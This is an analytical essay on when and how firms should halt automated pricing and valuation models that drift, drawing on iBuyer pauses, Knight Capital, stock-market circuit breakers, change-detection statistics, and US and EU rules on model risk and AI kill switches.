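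In October 2011, ten months before the August 2012 failure, Knight had made a mistake closer to a valuation error. After a weekend test, a trading desk kept using the test data to generate automated price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the August failure.

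### Moonwell, February 2026

In a more recent failure, the lending platform Moonwell mistakenly valued a token at about a dollar, and trading bots took more than 1,000 of the tokens within minutes, according to AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026). Moonwell's team noticed the error soon after it began and tried to stop the system, but the platform's rules required special approval for urgent changes, and losses continued while the team waited.

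The cause was a misconfigured component, so this was a data fault, despite the headline. The delay would have been just as harmful if drift had made the price wrong. Approval rules make sense for changes to a price feed, since a hasty change can itself cause a failure. A company can keep such rules for changes and restarts and still let one person on duty stop the system.

Stopping automated decisions is harder for a lender than for a home buyer. If a token's price really has collapsed and the lender pauses sales of collateral, its loans may soon be worth more than the collateral. The lender should pause new borrowing at the same time, so that nobody can borrow against a price that may be wrong.

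### Designing a halt

Both companies noticed the problem before they could stop it. A company therefore needs to settle five things in advance.

Each trigger needs a measure, a level and a response. The earlier sample of 50 appraisals a month estimated overvaluation with a standard error of 0.74%, so the company could set an alert at an estimate of 1.5% and a halt at 2.25%. If the model were sound, chance would cause an alert about once in four years and a halt about once in 70 years. If the model overvalued houses by 3%, the estimate would have an 84% chance of exceeding the halt level at each monthly check. The company also needs a limit on the money tied up in houses it owns or has under contract, and a rule for missing data. If appraisals stop arriving, it should treat that as a failed check, as bank regulators do.

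The halt should sit between the final offer and the owner, in software that the pricing model cannot change. If it comes after the overlays, it can also stop errors that managers added. Every offer has to pass through it, including offers from partner websites and those staff send by hand, because bad offers can still go out through a single missed route, as bad orders did through Knight's eighth server. The safest version sends offers only while it has current permission from the monitoring system, so offers stop if the connection breaks. The pricing model can keep running while offers are halted.

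**Open offers and signed contracts.** Owners may still accept offers sent before a halt. The company should keep offer periods short and state in each offer whether the company can withdraw it. A signed contract generally binds the company unless its terms allow the company to cancel. Inspection clauses cover defects in the house, and a company that used one to cancel because the market fell would probably face disputes.

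Several groups need to know when automated offers stop. Sales staff must stop promising offers, and homeowners waiting for one need an honest answer. The finance team has to find the cash for purchases still due to close. The people who repair and resell the houses need to know whether to cut asking prices.

**The conditions for restarting.** The company should write these down before any halt, when nobody is under pressure to resume buying.

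### One company, one market fall

Suppose a company values 1,000 houses a month and signs about 100 contracts a week, at an average price of $300,000. Each purchase closes four weeks after signing, and the house resells 14 weeks after that, so the company normally has 400 houses under contract and owns another 1,400.

House prices suddenly fall by 3%, or $9,000 a house, but the model's valuations don't fall with them. To detect the error, the company needs a month of valuations and two more weeks for the appraisals, so it halts automated decisions after six weeks.

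| Houses | Number | Loss | Effect of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned or under contract when prices fell | 1,800 | $16.2m | None |
| Contracts signed in the next six weeks | 600 | $5.4m | None, though an earlier halt would have helped |
| Open offers that owners would accept | 100 | $0.9m | Avoids the loss if the company withdraws the offers |
| Contracts in each later week | 100 | $0.9m a week | Avoids the loss |

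By the time the company halts, it has lost $21.6 million, as much as it would lose on another 24 weeks of buying. No alarm could have prevented three quarters of that loss, because the company had agreed the prices before the market fell. It must still pay about $120 million over the next four weeks for the 400 houses under contract.

With a different kind of drift, halting earlier would prevent a larger share of the loss. If a rival starts to attract the owners of sound houses, the first 1,800 houses keep their value and the company loses only $5.4 million, nearly all of it avoidable with a fast enough alarm. Adverse selection also increases the avoidable loss. If acceptance rose after the market fall as much as in the earlier example, the company would sign about 170 contracts a week, and the $5.4 million would grow to about $9 million.

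Paying owners to cancel can reduce the company's losses, for example when a $4,000 payment avoids a $9,000 loss. But the owners most willing to cancel are those who could get a similar price elsewhere. Those whose houses the model had overvalued most would hold the company to its contract.

Zillow was in a worse position than this company because it was growing so fast. It sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021), less than a third of the number it bought, so its inventory grew by more than 500 homes a week. It stopped signing new contracts in October but still bought homes in the fourth quarter. The further loss Zillow Group forecast for that quarter works out at about $28,000 to $31,000 for each of those homes.

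### Starting again

Before it restarts the model, the company has to know why it failed. A market fall calls for a refit on recent prices, while a faulty feed or overlay has to be repaired. Waiting a fixed period is a poor substitute for finding the cause. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream in which real drift followed soon after a spell of corrupt data. In all 30 runs, a policy with a fixed waiting period still could not retrain when the drift arrived, whereas RAR had already ended its hold because it had checked that the data were clean. RAR's accuracy over the stream was 67%, compared with 62% for the fixed wait. The researchers designed this stream to show a difference after an earlier stream had not shown one, so the result shows only that such cases can occur.

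The repaired model should then make no offers and only value houses that other people have just sold. The developer must not have used these sales for the repair, or the test will make the new version look more accurate than it is. Someone other than the developer should judge the result.

That test can't cover adverse selection, because a company has to make offers to learn who would accept them. It therefore has to resume on a small scale. If appraisals differ from the model's values with a standard deviation of 8%, the company needs about 173 of them to be 95% confident that its overvaluation on purchases is within one percentage point of normal, even when the sample shows no excess. That is more than three times the monthly sample that triggered the halt. At 20 contracts a week, the appraisals would take nearly nine weeks and cost about $87,000. If the model were still 3% too high, the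 company would lose about $180,000 a week while it checked, compared with $900,000 a week at full volume.

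## Whether halts should be automatic

A company can let software stop its offers as soon as a monitor reaches a set level, or it can send the alarm to a manager who then decides. The argument for the automatic version has four premises:

1. Monitoring can detect drift before most of the loss occurs.
2. Losses keep growing while automated decisions continue.
3. People respond too slowly, or have reasons not to stop.
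4. A halt costs less than the loss it prevents.

If all four claims are true, waiting for a manager only adds to the loss. But there is a serious objection to each, and the first is false as stated when the whole market falls.

### Whether detection comes in time

In the example of the 3% market fall, three quarters of the loss came from houses the company had already agreed to buy, so even an instant alarm could not have prevented that part.

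Small errors also take a long time to find. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulate a series of numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible on a graph, and a good test takes about 500 further observations to detect it. If valuation errors have a standard deviation of 10%, a shift of that size is a 1% overvaluation. At 25 sales a week, 500 observations take 20 weeks. Timans and colleagues can put a limit on their betting test's detection time only under certain conditions, and they also assume that outcomes arrive without delay.

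The argument requires only that the alarm come while halting can still prevent losses greater than the cost of the halt. The company bears the loss on the houses it already owns whether it halts or not, so that loss should not affect the decision. In the example, the alarm came early enough, because each further week of buying would have lost another $900,000.

### Whether losses keep growing

Losses sometimes stop without a halt. Daily recalibration like Opendoor's may bring offers back into line with the market, or prices may recover.

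But losses can also speed up. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a version of the detection problem in which each period of delay costs more than the one before, as when financial losses compound. If every week costs 10% more than the last, ten weeks of delay cost as much as 16 weeks at the initial rate. The best test for this case is a CUSUM with a small constant added to the score each week, so the alarm goes off sooner. A fast-growing iBuyer, such as Zillow in 2021, faces similarly rising losses from delay.

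The second premise therefore holds as long as nothing corrects the offers. A company that recalibrates daily can use new appraisals to check whether the gap has closed and lift the halt if it has.

### Whether people stop too late

There is good evidence that people are too slow to halt fast systems. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. A cleaner comparison of automatic and manual halts comes from March 2020, when US share prices fell so fast that they set off a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a price move of a set size. The stock exchanges halted automatically, while the futures exchange CME halted manually after hearing the news on a conference call, which took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report* (2021).

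A delay of a minute matters little to a company that buys homes. Opendoor signs 76 contracts a day, or about three an hour, so it would lose less than $40,000 if a manager took an hour to respond to a 3% overvaluation.

For companies like this, the third premise depends on whether managers want to stop. The investors suing Zillow allege that its managers did not. According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal, a senior vice-president called the shortfall in purchases "code red" in early 2021. Even if the allegation is false, an incentive not to stop is plausible in any company that sets purchase targets, because stopping immediately reduces the number of houses bought and nobody sees the losses it prevents.

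The main evidence that halts need not be automatic is that managers at several iBuyers stopped buying within days when the pandemic began. But the danger was obvious to everyone then, and their rivals were stopping too. When a single company's model drifts, its managers have neither of these reasons to stop.

### The cost threshold

The fourth premise can't be true of every halt, because some alarms are false. It can be true on average, if the company halts only when drift is likely enough. Let p be the probability that the model has drifted, C the cost of a needless halt and L the net loss that a justified halt avoids. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and continuing has an expected cost of p × L. The company should therefore halt when

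p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C is $200,000 a day and L is $1.8 million a day. The threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 10%. At that probability, halting and continuing both have an expected cost of $180,000 a day.

L is net of the company's normal profit, so it is smaller than the fall in the value of the houses. Suppose the company that signs 100 contracts a week normally earns $3,000 on each house. A needless halt then costs it $300,000 a week. If prices fall by 3%, or $9,000 a house, the company loses $6,000 on each house it buys, so a halt saves $600,000 a week and the threshold is 33%. If prices fall by only 1%, the company breaks even, and a halt saves nothing even if drift is certain.

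The rule requires the probability that the model has drifted given an alarm, which differs from the test's false-alarm rate. Suppose a test raises an alarm in every week with drift and in 5% of weeks without it. If 2% of weeks have drift, only 29% of alarms will be correct.

### Shiryaev's problem

A company faces this decision every week, and next week it will know more. In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out when to stop if the evidence arrives bit by bit. Drift begins at an unknown time, with the same small probability ρ in each period. The aim is to minimise

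probability of a false alarm + c × average detection delay

where c is the cost of one period's delay, measured in false alarms. Halme and Koivunen give the solution, which has three steps each week:

1. **Allow for new drift.** If p was last week's probability of drift, it is now q = p + (1 − p) × ρ.
2. **Weigh the new evidence.** R is how many times more likely this week's result is under drift than with a sound model. The updated probability is qR / (qR + 1 − q).
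3. **Stop** if the updated probability has reached a fixed threshold, b.

Shiryaev proved that no other rule does better than this one under these assumptions. The table applies the rule to the ten weeks of sales used earlier to illustrate CUSUM, when the model began to overvalue houses in week 3. The chance of new drift is 2% a week. For a drift of 1% and a standard error of 1%, R is e^(z − 0.5), where z is the week's average error in per cent.

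| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (%) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Probability of drift | 1% | 1% | 8% | 14% | 34% | 31% | 54% | 69% | 86% | 93% |

The CUSUM raised its alarm in week 10, when the probability was 93%. A company with a threshold of 10% would have halted in week 4, and one with a threshold of 33% in week 5.

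The best value of b differs from C / (C + L) because Shiryaev's model treats a false alarm as a single, final event. If a company could halt and restart at no cost, and learned just as much while halted, it could apply the simple rule afresh each day and would gain nothing by waiting. But restarting usually costs something, so the company should halt only when the probability is somewhat above C / (C + L) and restart only when it is somewhat below.

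A low threshold can also cause many false alarms. With Shiryaev's rule, the probability that an alarm is false is at most 1 − b, where b is the threshold. A company that halts at 90% can expect no more than one in ten halts to be needless, but at 10%, nearly nine in ten may be. The low threshold can still be the cheapest policy, though managers may doubt that after repeated false alarms.

### When C and L are unknown

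Few companies know C or L well. C includes customers who never come back, and L depends on how large the drift turns out to be. The threshold depends only on their ratio, but that can also be very uncertain. If C is between $100,000 and $400,000 a day and L is between $0.9 million and $3.6 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 31%. A 3% threshold would be useless in practice, because with a 2% chance of new drift each week, two weeks without any data would raise the probability of drift to 4% and stop a sound model.

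Good evidence makes the exact threshold less important. The estimate of overvaluation from the earlier sample of 50 appraisals had a standard error of 0.74%. Suppose the company had believed beforehand that there was a 5% chance its model was 3% too high, and that otherwise the model was sound. It would halt at an estimated overvaluation of 1.6% if its threshold were a 10% chance that the model was too high, 1.9% if it were 33%, and 2.4% if it were 90%. A company that can't agree on its costs may do better to buy more appraisals than to argue about C.

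The firm can also avoid putting a price on false alarms. Halme and Koivunen explain that, for the right c, minimising Shiryaev's combined cost is equivalent to minimising the delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. Managers can then decide what share of halts may be needless and set b to match.

The chance of drift, ρ, is usually a guess too. When ρ is unknown, CUSUM is the safe choice because it minimises the worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation, setting each to raise a false alarm every 1,000 observations on average. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change came at the start. Shiryaev's test detected many later changes faster, whether it assumed a change once in 50 observations or once in 1,000.

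Their formula for the minimum delay also shows how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. With a weekly standard error of 1%, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of a 1% drift by about 4.6 weeks, but delays detection of a 3% drift by only half a week. A company that mainly fears large errors can therefore choose a trigger that rarely gives false alarms.

### The home-buying halts of spring 2020

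The best real test of a halt in this business came at the start of the pandemic, when people made every decision to suspend home purchases. Redfin stopped buying homes through its RedfinNow arm on March 18, 2020. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, wrote that "no one can say what a fair price is right now", Business Insider reported. Opendoor, which had been buying about 40 times as many homes, stopped within 24 hours of Redfin, according to *iBuyers Pause Purchases During Pandemic* (2020). Zillow followed on March 23, and The Real Deal's *Zillow latest iBuyer to press pause* (2020) quoted its chief executive as wanting to preserve capital. Offerpad had also stopped by the end of the month.

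No test on resale prices could have raised an alarm that soon. Kelman had a faster signal in home-buying demand. RISMedia's *COVID-19 How iBuyers Are Responding to State Mandates and Market Shifts* (2020) reported that growth in demand had dropped from nearly 27% a year in January and February to 1% in the latest week. But the managers were also reacting to things a drift monitor would not have measured. They faced lockdowns, and Opendoor (2021) gave the safety of customers and staff as its reason.

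Restarting took much longer:

| Company | Stopped | First purchases or offers again | All markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redfin | March 18 | Early May, in three markets | Not reported |
| Opendoor | March 18 or 19 | May | August 18 |
| Zillow | March 23 | Second quarter | August |

Redfin lifted its hold after demand strengthened in late April, according to RISMedia's *iBuyers Begin to Lift Coronavirus-Related Holds on Business* (2020). Opendoor, which first had to make its inspections contact-free, resumed buying in all of its markets in August, according to Falcon's *Opendoor Resumes iBuying in All of Its Markets* (2020). None of the companies seems to have published a measurable condition for restarting. Masunaga and Khouri reported that Zillow's chief executive said it would resume once "we feel the housing market is functioning".

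The halts let the companies sell the homes they owned. Zillow sold 1,437 homes in the second quarter, bought 86 and had 440 left, according to HousingWire's *Despite pandemic, Zillow Group reported increase in revenue*. Opendoor's inventory of homes fell from $1,312 million at the end of 2019 to $152 million by the end of September 2020. Selling these homes would have saved the companies a lot of money if prices had collapsed, but they didn't. Zillow Group credited a "resilient housing market" for home sales that beat its forecast.

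Opendoor then had little to sell. Its revenue fell from $4.7 billion in 2019 to $2.6 billion in 2020, and its share of sales in its markets fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. But its net loss shrank from $339 million to $287 million, according to The Real Deal's *Opendoor revenue plunged 45% in 2020* (2021). The company had cut staff in April and earned better margins on the homes it sold.

These figures allow a rough estimate of C. Opendoor's gross profit fell by $81.5 million, from $301.3 million to $219.8 million, according to S&P Global. That is about $540,000 a day over the five months it took to return to every market. Opendoor had sold about $13 million of homes a day in 2019, so a 10% fall in prices would have cost it $1.3 million a day if it had kept buying at that pace. Subtracting the $540,000 of normal profit leaves an L of $760,000, which gives a threshold of a little over 40%. Considering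 prices alone, the pause was right only if managers thought the probability of a 10% fall was above that threshold. That was a reasonable belief in March 2020, though it turned out to be wrong.

The estimate ignores the operating costs that Opendoor saved, and the company's smaller net loss suggests that the true short-term cost was much lower. The estimate also leaves out the sales that Opendoor lost in 2021 because it had so few homes in stock. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the cost came from the length of the halt, which an automatic trigger would not have shortened.

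### Halts that make things worse

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the 1980s, and China's experience is the usual argument against them. From January 1, 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the timeline. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the index had fallen past 7%. On January 7, it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market had lost more than 10% in four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule from January 8.

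Traders who expect a halt probably sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit. They found no such pattern in a period without circuit breakers, even though it included a fall large enough to have triggered one. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently near the limit, but nobody offered to take the other side of more trades. However, ordinary volatility did not rise, and four trading days are too few to support firm conclusions.

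*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same behaviour and tests the model on futures on the S&P 500, the main US share index. Volatility and trading rose as the market neared the 7% fall that triggers a US halt. Some of this increase would happen in any sharp fall, so the data support the model but don't prove that the circuit breaker was the cause.

### Halts that help

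The United States had four such halts in March 2020. The Working Group, which consisted of exchanges and broker regulators, with advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Volatility subsided after trading resumed, but nobody can say whether it would have anyway. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to trade. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, one of the critics, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction that month and probably would have been fine without the halts.

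Better evidence comes from Tokyo, where the exchange pauses trading in a single share after a sharp price move. The limit is a fixed number of yen for each range of share prices, so a similar percentage move can trigger a pause in one share but not in another. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) uses this difference to separate the effect of the pauses from that of the news behind them. Across 500 large companies between 2014 and 2021, pauses reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The order book stayed open during each pause, and traders used the time to place orders on the opposite side of the book.

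Studies elsewhere disagree. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq helped traders find the right price but made trading more volatile afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada point out that this study compared pauses with price moves from before the rule existed, when the market may have differed in other ways. Their own method is more convincing, but they found smaller benefits for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a halt would matter most.

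### An exchange and a single buyer

An iBuyer's halt removes only one buyer, unlike an exchange halt, which stops everyone from selling. Homeowners can still sell through an estate agent, so they have little reason to rush to sell before a halt. They also don't know how close the company's monitor is to its limit, whereas anyone can watch a share index fall.

A smaller rush could still happen if owners with open offers learn that a halt is coming. They may accept at once, and those with overvalued houses have the most to gain. The company should keep its trigger levels private and stop the offers before it announces anything. Lenders on crypto platforms have a problem closer to China's, because customers who expect a freeze may withdraw their money while they can.

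The benefits don't transfer well either. Tokyo's pauses work because new orders arrive and correct the price. When an iBuyer stops, no one sends it a better valuation, so it only avoids losses and gains time to investigate.

Two lessons do carry over. First, Chen told Vereckey that a falling price alone doesn't show that a market has stopped working, and that regulators should look for more direct evidence. A drift monitor meets this standard if it measures the gap between estimates and prices, since a company has no reason to halt a model whose estimates follow a falling market. Second, a fixed wait, like China's 15 minutes, is a poor condition for restarting. The Tokyo exchange ends a pause as soon as new orders bring the price back within the limit.

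### Companies stopping together and customers turned away

If several companies use similar models and data, their halts may coincide. Sellers then lose many buyers at once, which lowers prices further and triggers more halts. The spring of 2020 was a mild example. iBuyers made 0.2% of US home purchases in the third quarter, down from 0.9% a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). A change that small could hardly move national house prices. This objection to automatic halts is much stronger where automated firms do most of the buying or lending, as on crypto platforms, because a threshold based only on a firm's own costs leaves out the harm to everyone else. In those markets, lowering offers or capping purchases would do less damage than a full stop.

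A halt also harms the customers it turns away. In March 2020 Offerpad still let owners request an offer on its website but would not send one until it resumed. An owner who needs to move next month may have to accept less from someone else. Refused borrowers can be worse off than that owner because they may have no other lender. Timans and colleagues list denying loans by default among the costly responses that a false alarm can trigger.

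C should include this harm. If the buyer in the earlier example counts a loss of $1,000 for each of the 100 owners it turns away in a week, C rises from $300,000 to $400,000 and the threshold rises from 33% to 40%. The higher threshold makes needless halts rarer but still allows justified ones.

### Outsiders and managers who interfere

Outsiders may be able to set off an automatic halt deliberately. In the mathematical model of *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023), one trader's order can use up enough of the available offers to trigger an exchange's halt. A rival could try something similar with an iBuyer by requesting hundreds of offers, accepting them all and never signing. If the iBuyer halts whenever acceptances jump, the rival can then buy homes in that city without competing against it.

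The company can base the halt on evidence that is hard to fake, such as completed sales or appraisals of houses chosen at random. A jump in accepted offers could then trigger extra appraisals, and the company would halt only if they confirmed the problem. This delays a necessary halt by a week or two, which is probably tolerable for a company that buys homes but not for a trading firm.

Managers can get around an automatic halt by switching it off, raising its limit or sending offers by another route. Zillow had told investors about its guardrail well before it allegedly began adding to its own model's prices. A company with the same pressure to grow could override an automatic halt just as easily. Giving control of the limits to someone whose pay doesn't depend on purchases would help, as would recording every change. Regular tests would reveal a halt that someone has disconnected. The Working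 Group recommended that exchanges require key trading firms to take part in at least one test halt a year.

A chief executive who is determined to keep buying can still override these measures, but only by giving an order that is recorded.

### Fully automatic, or automatic with an override

A fully automatic halt lasts until the evidence meets the conditions for restarting. The alternative is a halt that takes effect unless a named person overrides it. In both cases, automated offers stop if nobody responds.

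The override is useful because people have information that the monitor lacks, for example that last week's low prices came from a bank selling 40 repossessed houses at once. The danger is that the same person may explain away real drift. Suppose C is $200,000 a day, L is $1.8 million a day, and the reviewer cancels 80% of needless halts.

| Probability of drift when the halt begins | Saving from cancelled needless halts, per day | Share of justified halts the reviewer can wrongly cancel before the override costs more than it saves |
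|---|---|---|
| 30% | $112,000 | 21% |
| 60% | $64,000 | 6% |
| 93% | $11,200 | 0.7% |

When the probability of drift is 30%, even a fairly careless reviewer is worth having, but at 93% almost no one is reliable enough to overrule a halt, especially under pressure to meet a target. A company should therefore set two thresholds for halting offers. At the lower one, a named person may restart the offers by giving a written reason, but the override expires after a day or so unless they renew it. At the higher one, nobody can restart the offers until someone outside the purchasing team has checked new evidence.

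The speed of the decisions determines whether a reviewer has time to act before a halt begins. A company that buys homes could give the reviewer an hour's notice and would sign about three contracts in that time. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, an hour would have cost $600 million, so a trading system has to halt before the reviewer decides.

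## What the rules require

Most rules on valuation models require a firm to check whether its model still works, but few require it to be able to halt the model's automated decisions. The main exception is automated trading. Elsewhere, a firm that builds a halt with an override usually does so by choice.

### The US banking guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's version of the new text is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, so it applies to a bank's house-price model as well as its credit scores.

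Two parts of the guidance deal with drift. Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with real outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a redeveloped model, depending on its own policy.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and the lender has set a guardrail of 5%. If 6% default, the lender could add two percentage points to every estimate, refit the model to recent loans or build a new one. The model can keep approving loans during this work, because the guidance doesn't list halting it as a response. The guidance suggests limiting a model's use only when a bank has to start using the model before validating it.

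SR 11-7 went further than SR 26-2. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and to give their control staff the authority to restrict the use of models. Under SR 26-2, the experts who challenge a model should have enough standing to bring about changes, and each bank decides how often to validate its models.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

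Simple arithmetic, such as a calculation in a spreadsheet, doesn't count as a model, so a fixed 5% overlay on every valuation would probably fall outside the definition, even if it caused a larger error than the model did.

### AI agents and kill switches

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers conventional machine-learning models. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out the risks of AI agents themselves.

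The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC bulletin that introduced the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The consultancy CRA still described this as planned on July 9 in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the request doesn't seem to have appeared since. A separate FDIC request mentions AI agents but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, as FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

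In June, unnamed sources said that US bank examiners were asking whether banks had kill switches for AI systems but were not yet prescribing any, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

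The OCC acted first, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners, on November 4. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence in general, so the framework applies to systems that banks already use. Several of its 16 components concern halting a system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists kill switches, circuit breakers, tested fallbacks and limits on how fast an agent can act. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions.

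The framework also covers whether human oversight is meaningful. Greenberg Traurig notes that a reviewer may need the information, time and authority to halt an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. For example, a person who has to approve 500 loans in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI imposes no legal duties. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly wrote about what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by their possible consequences and the system's autonomy. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as the most critical and Tier 4 as the least. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC attaches no fixed controls to any tier.

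Oddly, the scrutiny a valuation model brings can depend on the software that uses its estimates. If ordinary software uses a conventional model's estimate to approve loans, the model comes under SR 26-2, which contains nothing about a kill switch. If the bank replaces that software with an AI agent and keeps the same model, an examiner may ask how the bank would stop the agent. Yet drift in the model would cause the same losses in both cases.

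The OCC's framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner might therefore apply the same reasoning to ordinary loan software, but the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

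### The rule for valuing homes behind mortgages

US mortgage lending has a binding rule specifically for automated valuation models (AVMs). Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and six agencies published the final version on August 7, 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) in June 2026, with the version for credit unions under *Quality control standards*.

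The full text, in the FDIC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, requires lenders to adopt and maintain policies and control systems designed to meet five standards:

- Give good reason to trust the estimates.
- Guard against tampering with the data.
- Try to prevent conflicts of interest.
- Require "random sample testing and reviews".
- Obey the laws against discrimination.

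The rule binds mortgage originators and the firms that package mortgages into securities, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. It doesn't bind AVM developers. Some commenters objected that lenders don't control how developers build their models. The agencies replied that the law names lenders and issuers, and that lenders can work with their suppliers to comply. The rule doesn't cover an iBuyer's offer to buy a house with its own money, because that isn't a mortgage decision.

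The rule's requirement for "random sample testing" could be read to include monitoring after deployment. Because lenders have to maintain their controls, a single test before launch would probably not be enough. But the rule doesn't specify a sample size, testing frequency, maximum error or response to a bad result. A lender that tested 50 random valuations every January might satisfy the wording, even if house prices began to fall in February, 11 months before the next test.

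The agencies also excluded "portfolio monitoring", in which a lender uses an AVM to revalue the homes behind loans it has already made. This is different from monitoring the model itself. If a lender revalues 10,000 homes and finds that prices have dropped, the rule doesn't cover that revaluation. But the rule does apply if the lender then uses the new values to reduce customers' home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their houses, because those reductions are credit decisions.

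Most commenters on the proposal wanted this flexibility. They argued that AVMs vary too much for one set of tests, that detailed rules would soon become outdated and that small lenders could not afford them. A minority wanted minimum standards for testing. One commenter thought community banks might prefer clear instructions, and two others proposed combining standard tests with policies that each lender could adapt. The agencies chose flexibility, partly because banks already had detailed guidance on how to monitor models.

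That reason has since weakened. The guidance the agencies cited in 2024 included SR 11-7 and an OCC handbook on model risk, and both were withdrawn in April 2026. The agencies' separate appraisal guidelines still contain advice on AVMs, but the American Bankers Association and two other groups want regulators to align those guidelines with SR 26-2. In a letter reported in *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), they also propose raising the value below which a home loan needs no full appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000. The groups were responding to a presidential order of March 13, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to consider expanding the use of AI valuation tools.

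If regulators agree, lenders will rely on AVMs for more and larger loans, with less detailed advice on how to check them. The binding rule would still apply, but its five standards are too general to make up for the lost detail.

### Trading rules that require a means of stopping

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker's systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 led to the SEC's first case under the rule.

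The European Union has required a kill switch for algorithmic trading since January 2018. An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem.

The same EU regulation requires an automatic halt. A firm must limit how many times a strategy can repeat the same action, and once the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The stricter of the two halts proposed earlier for home buyers also lasts until a person decides to end it.

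Both sets of rules can prevent losses from a drifting model, although neither requires anyone to detect drift. Suppose a model values a share at $50 while the market price is $40, and the broker blocks any purchase more than 5% above the market. The broker will block an order at $50 because the limit is $42. It can do this without knowing whether the error came from drift, bad data or a careless overlay.

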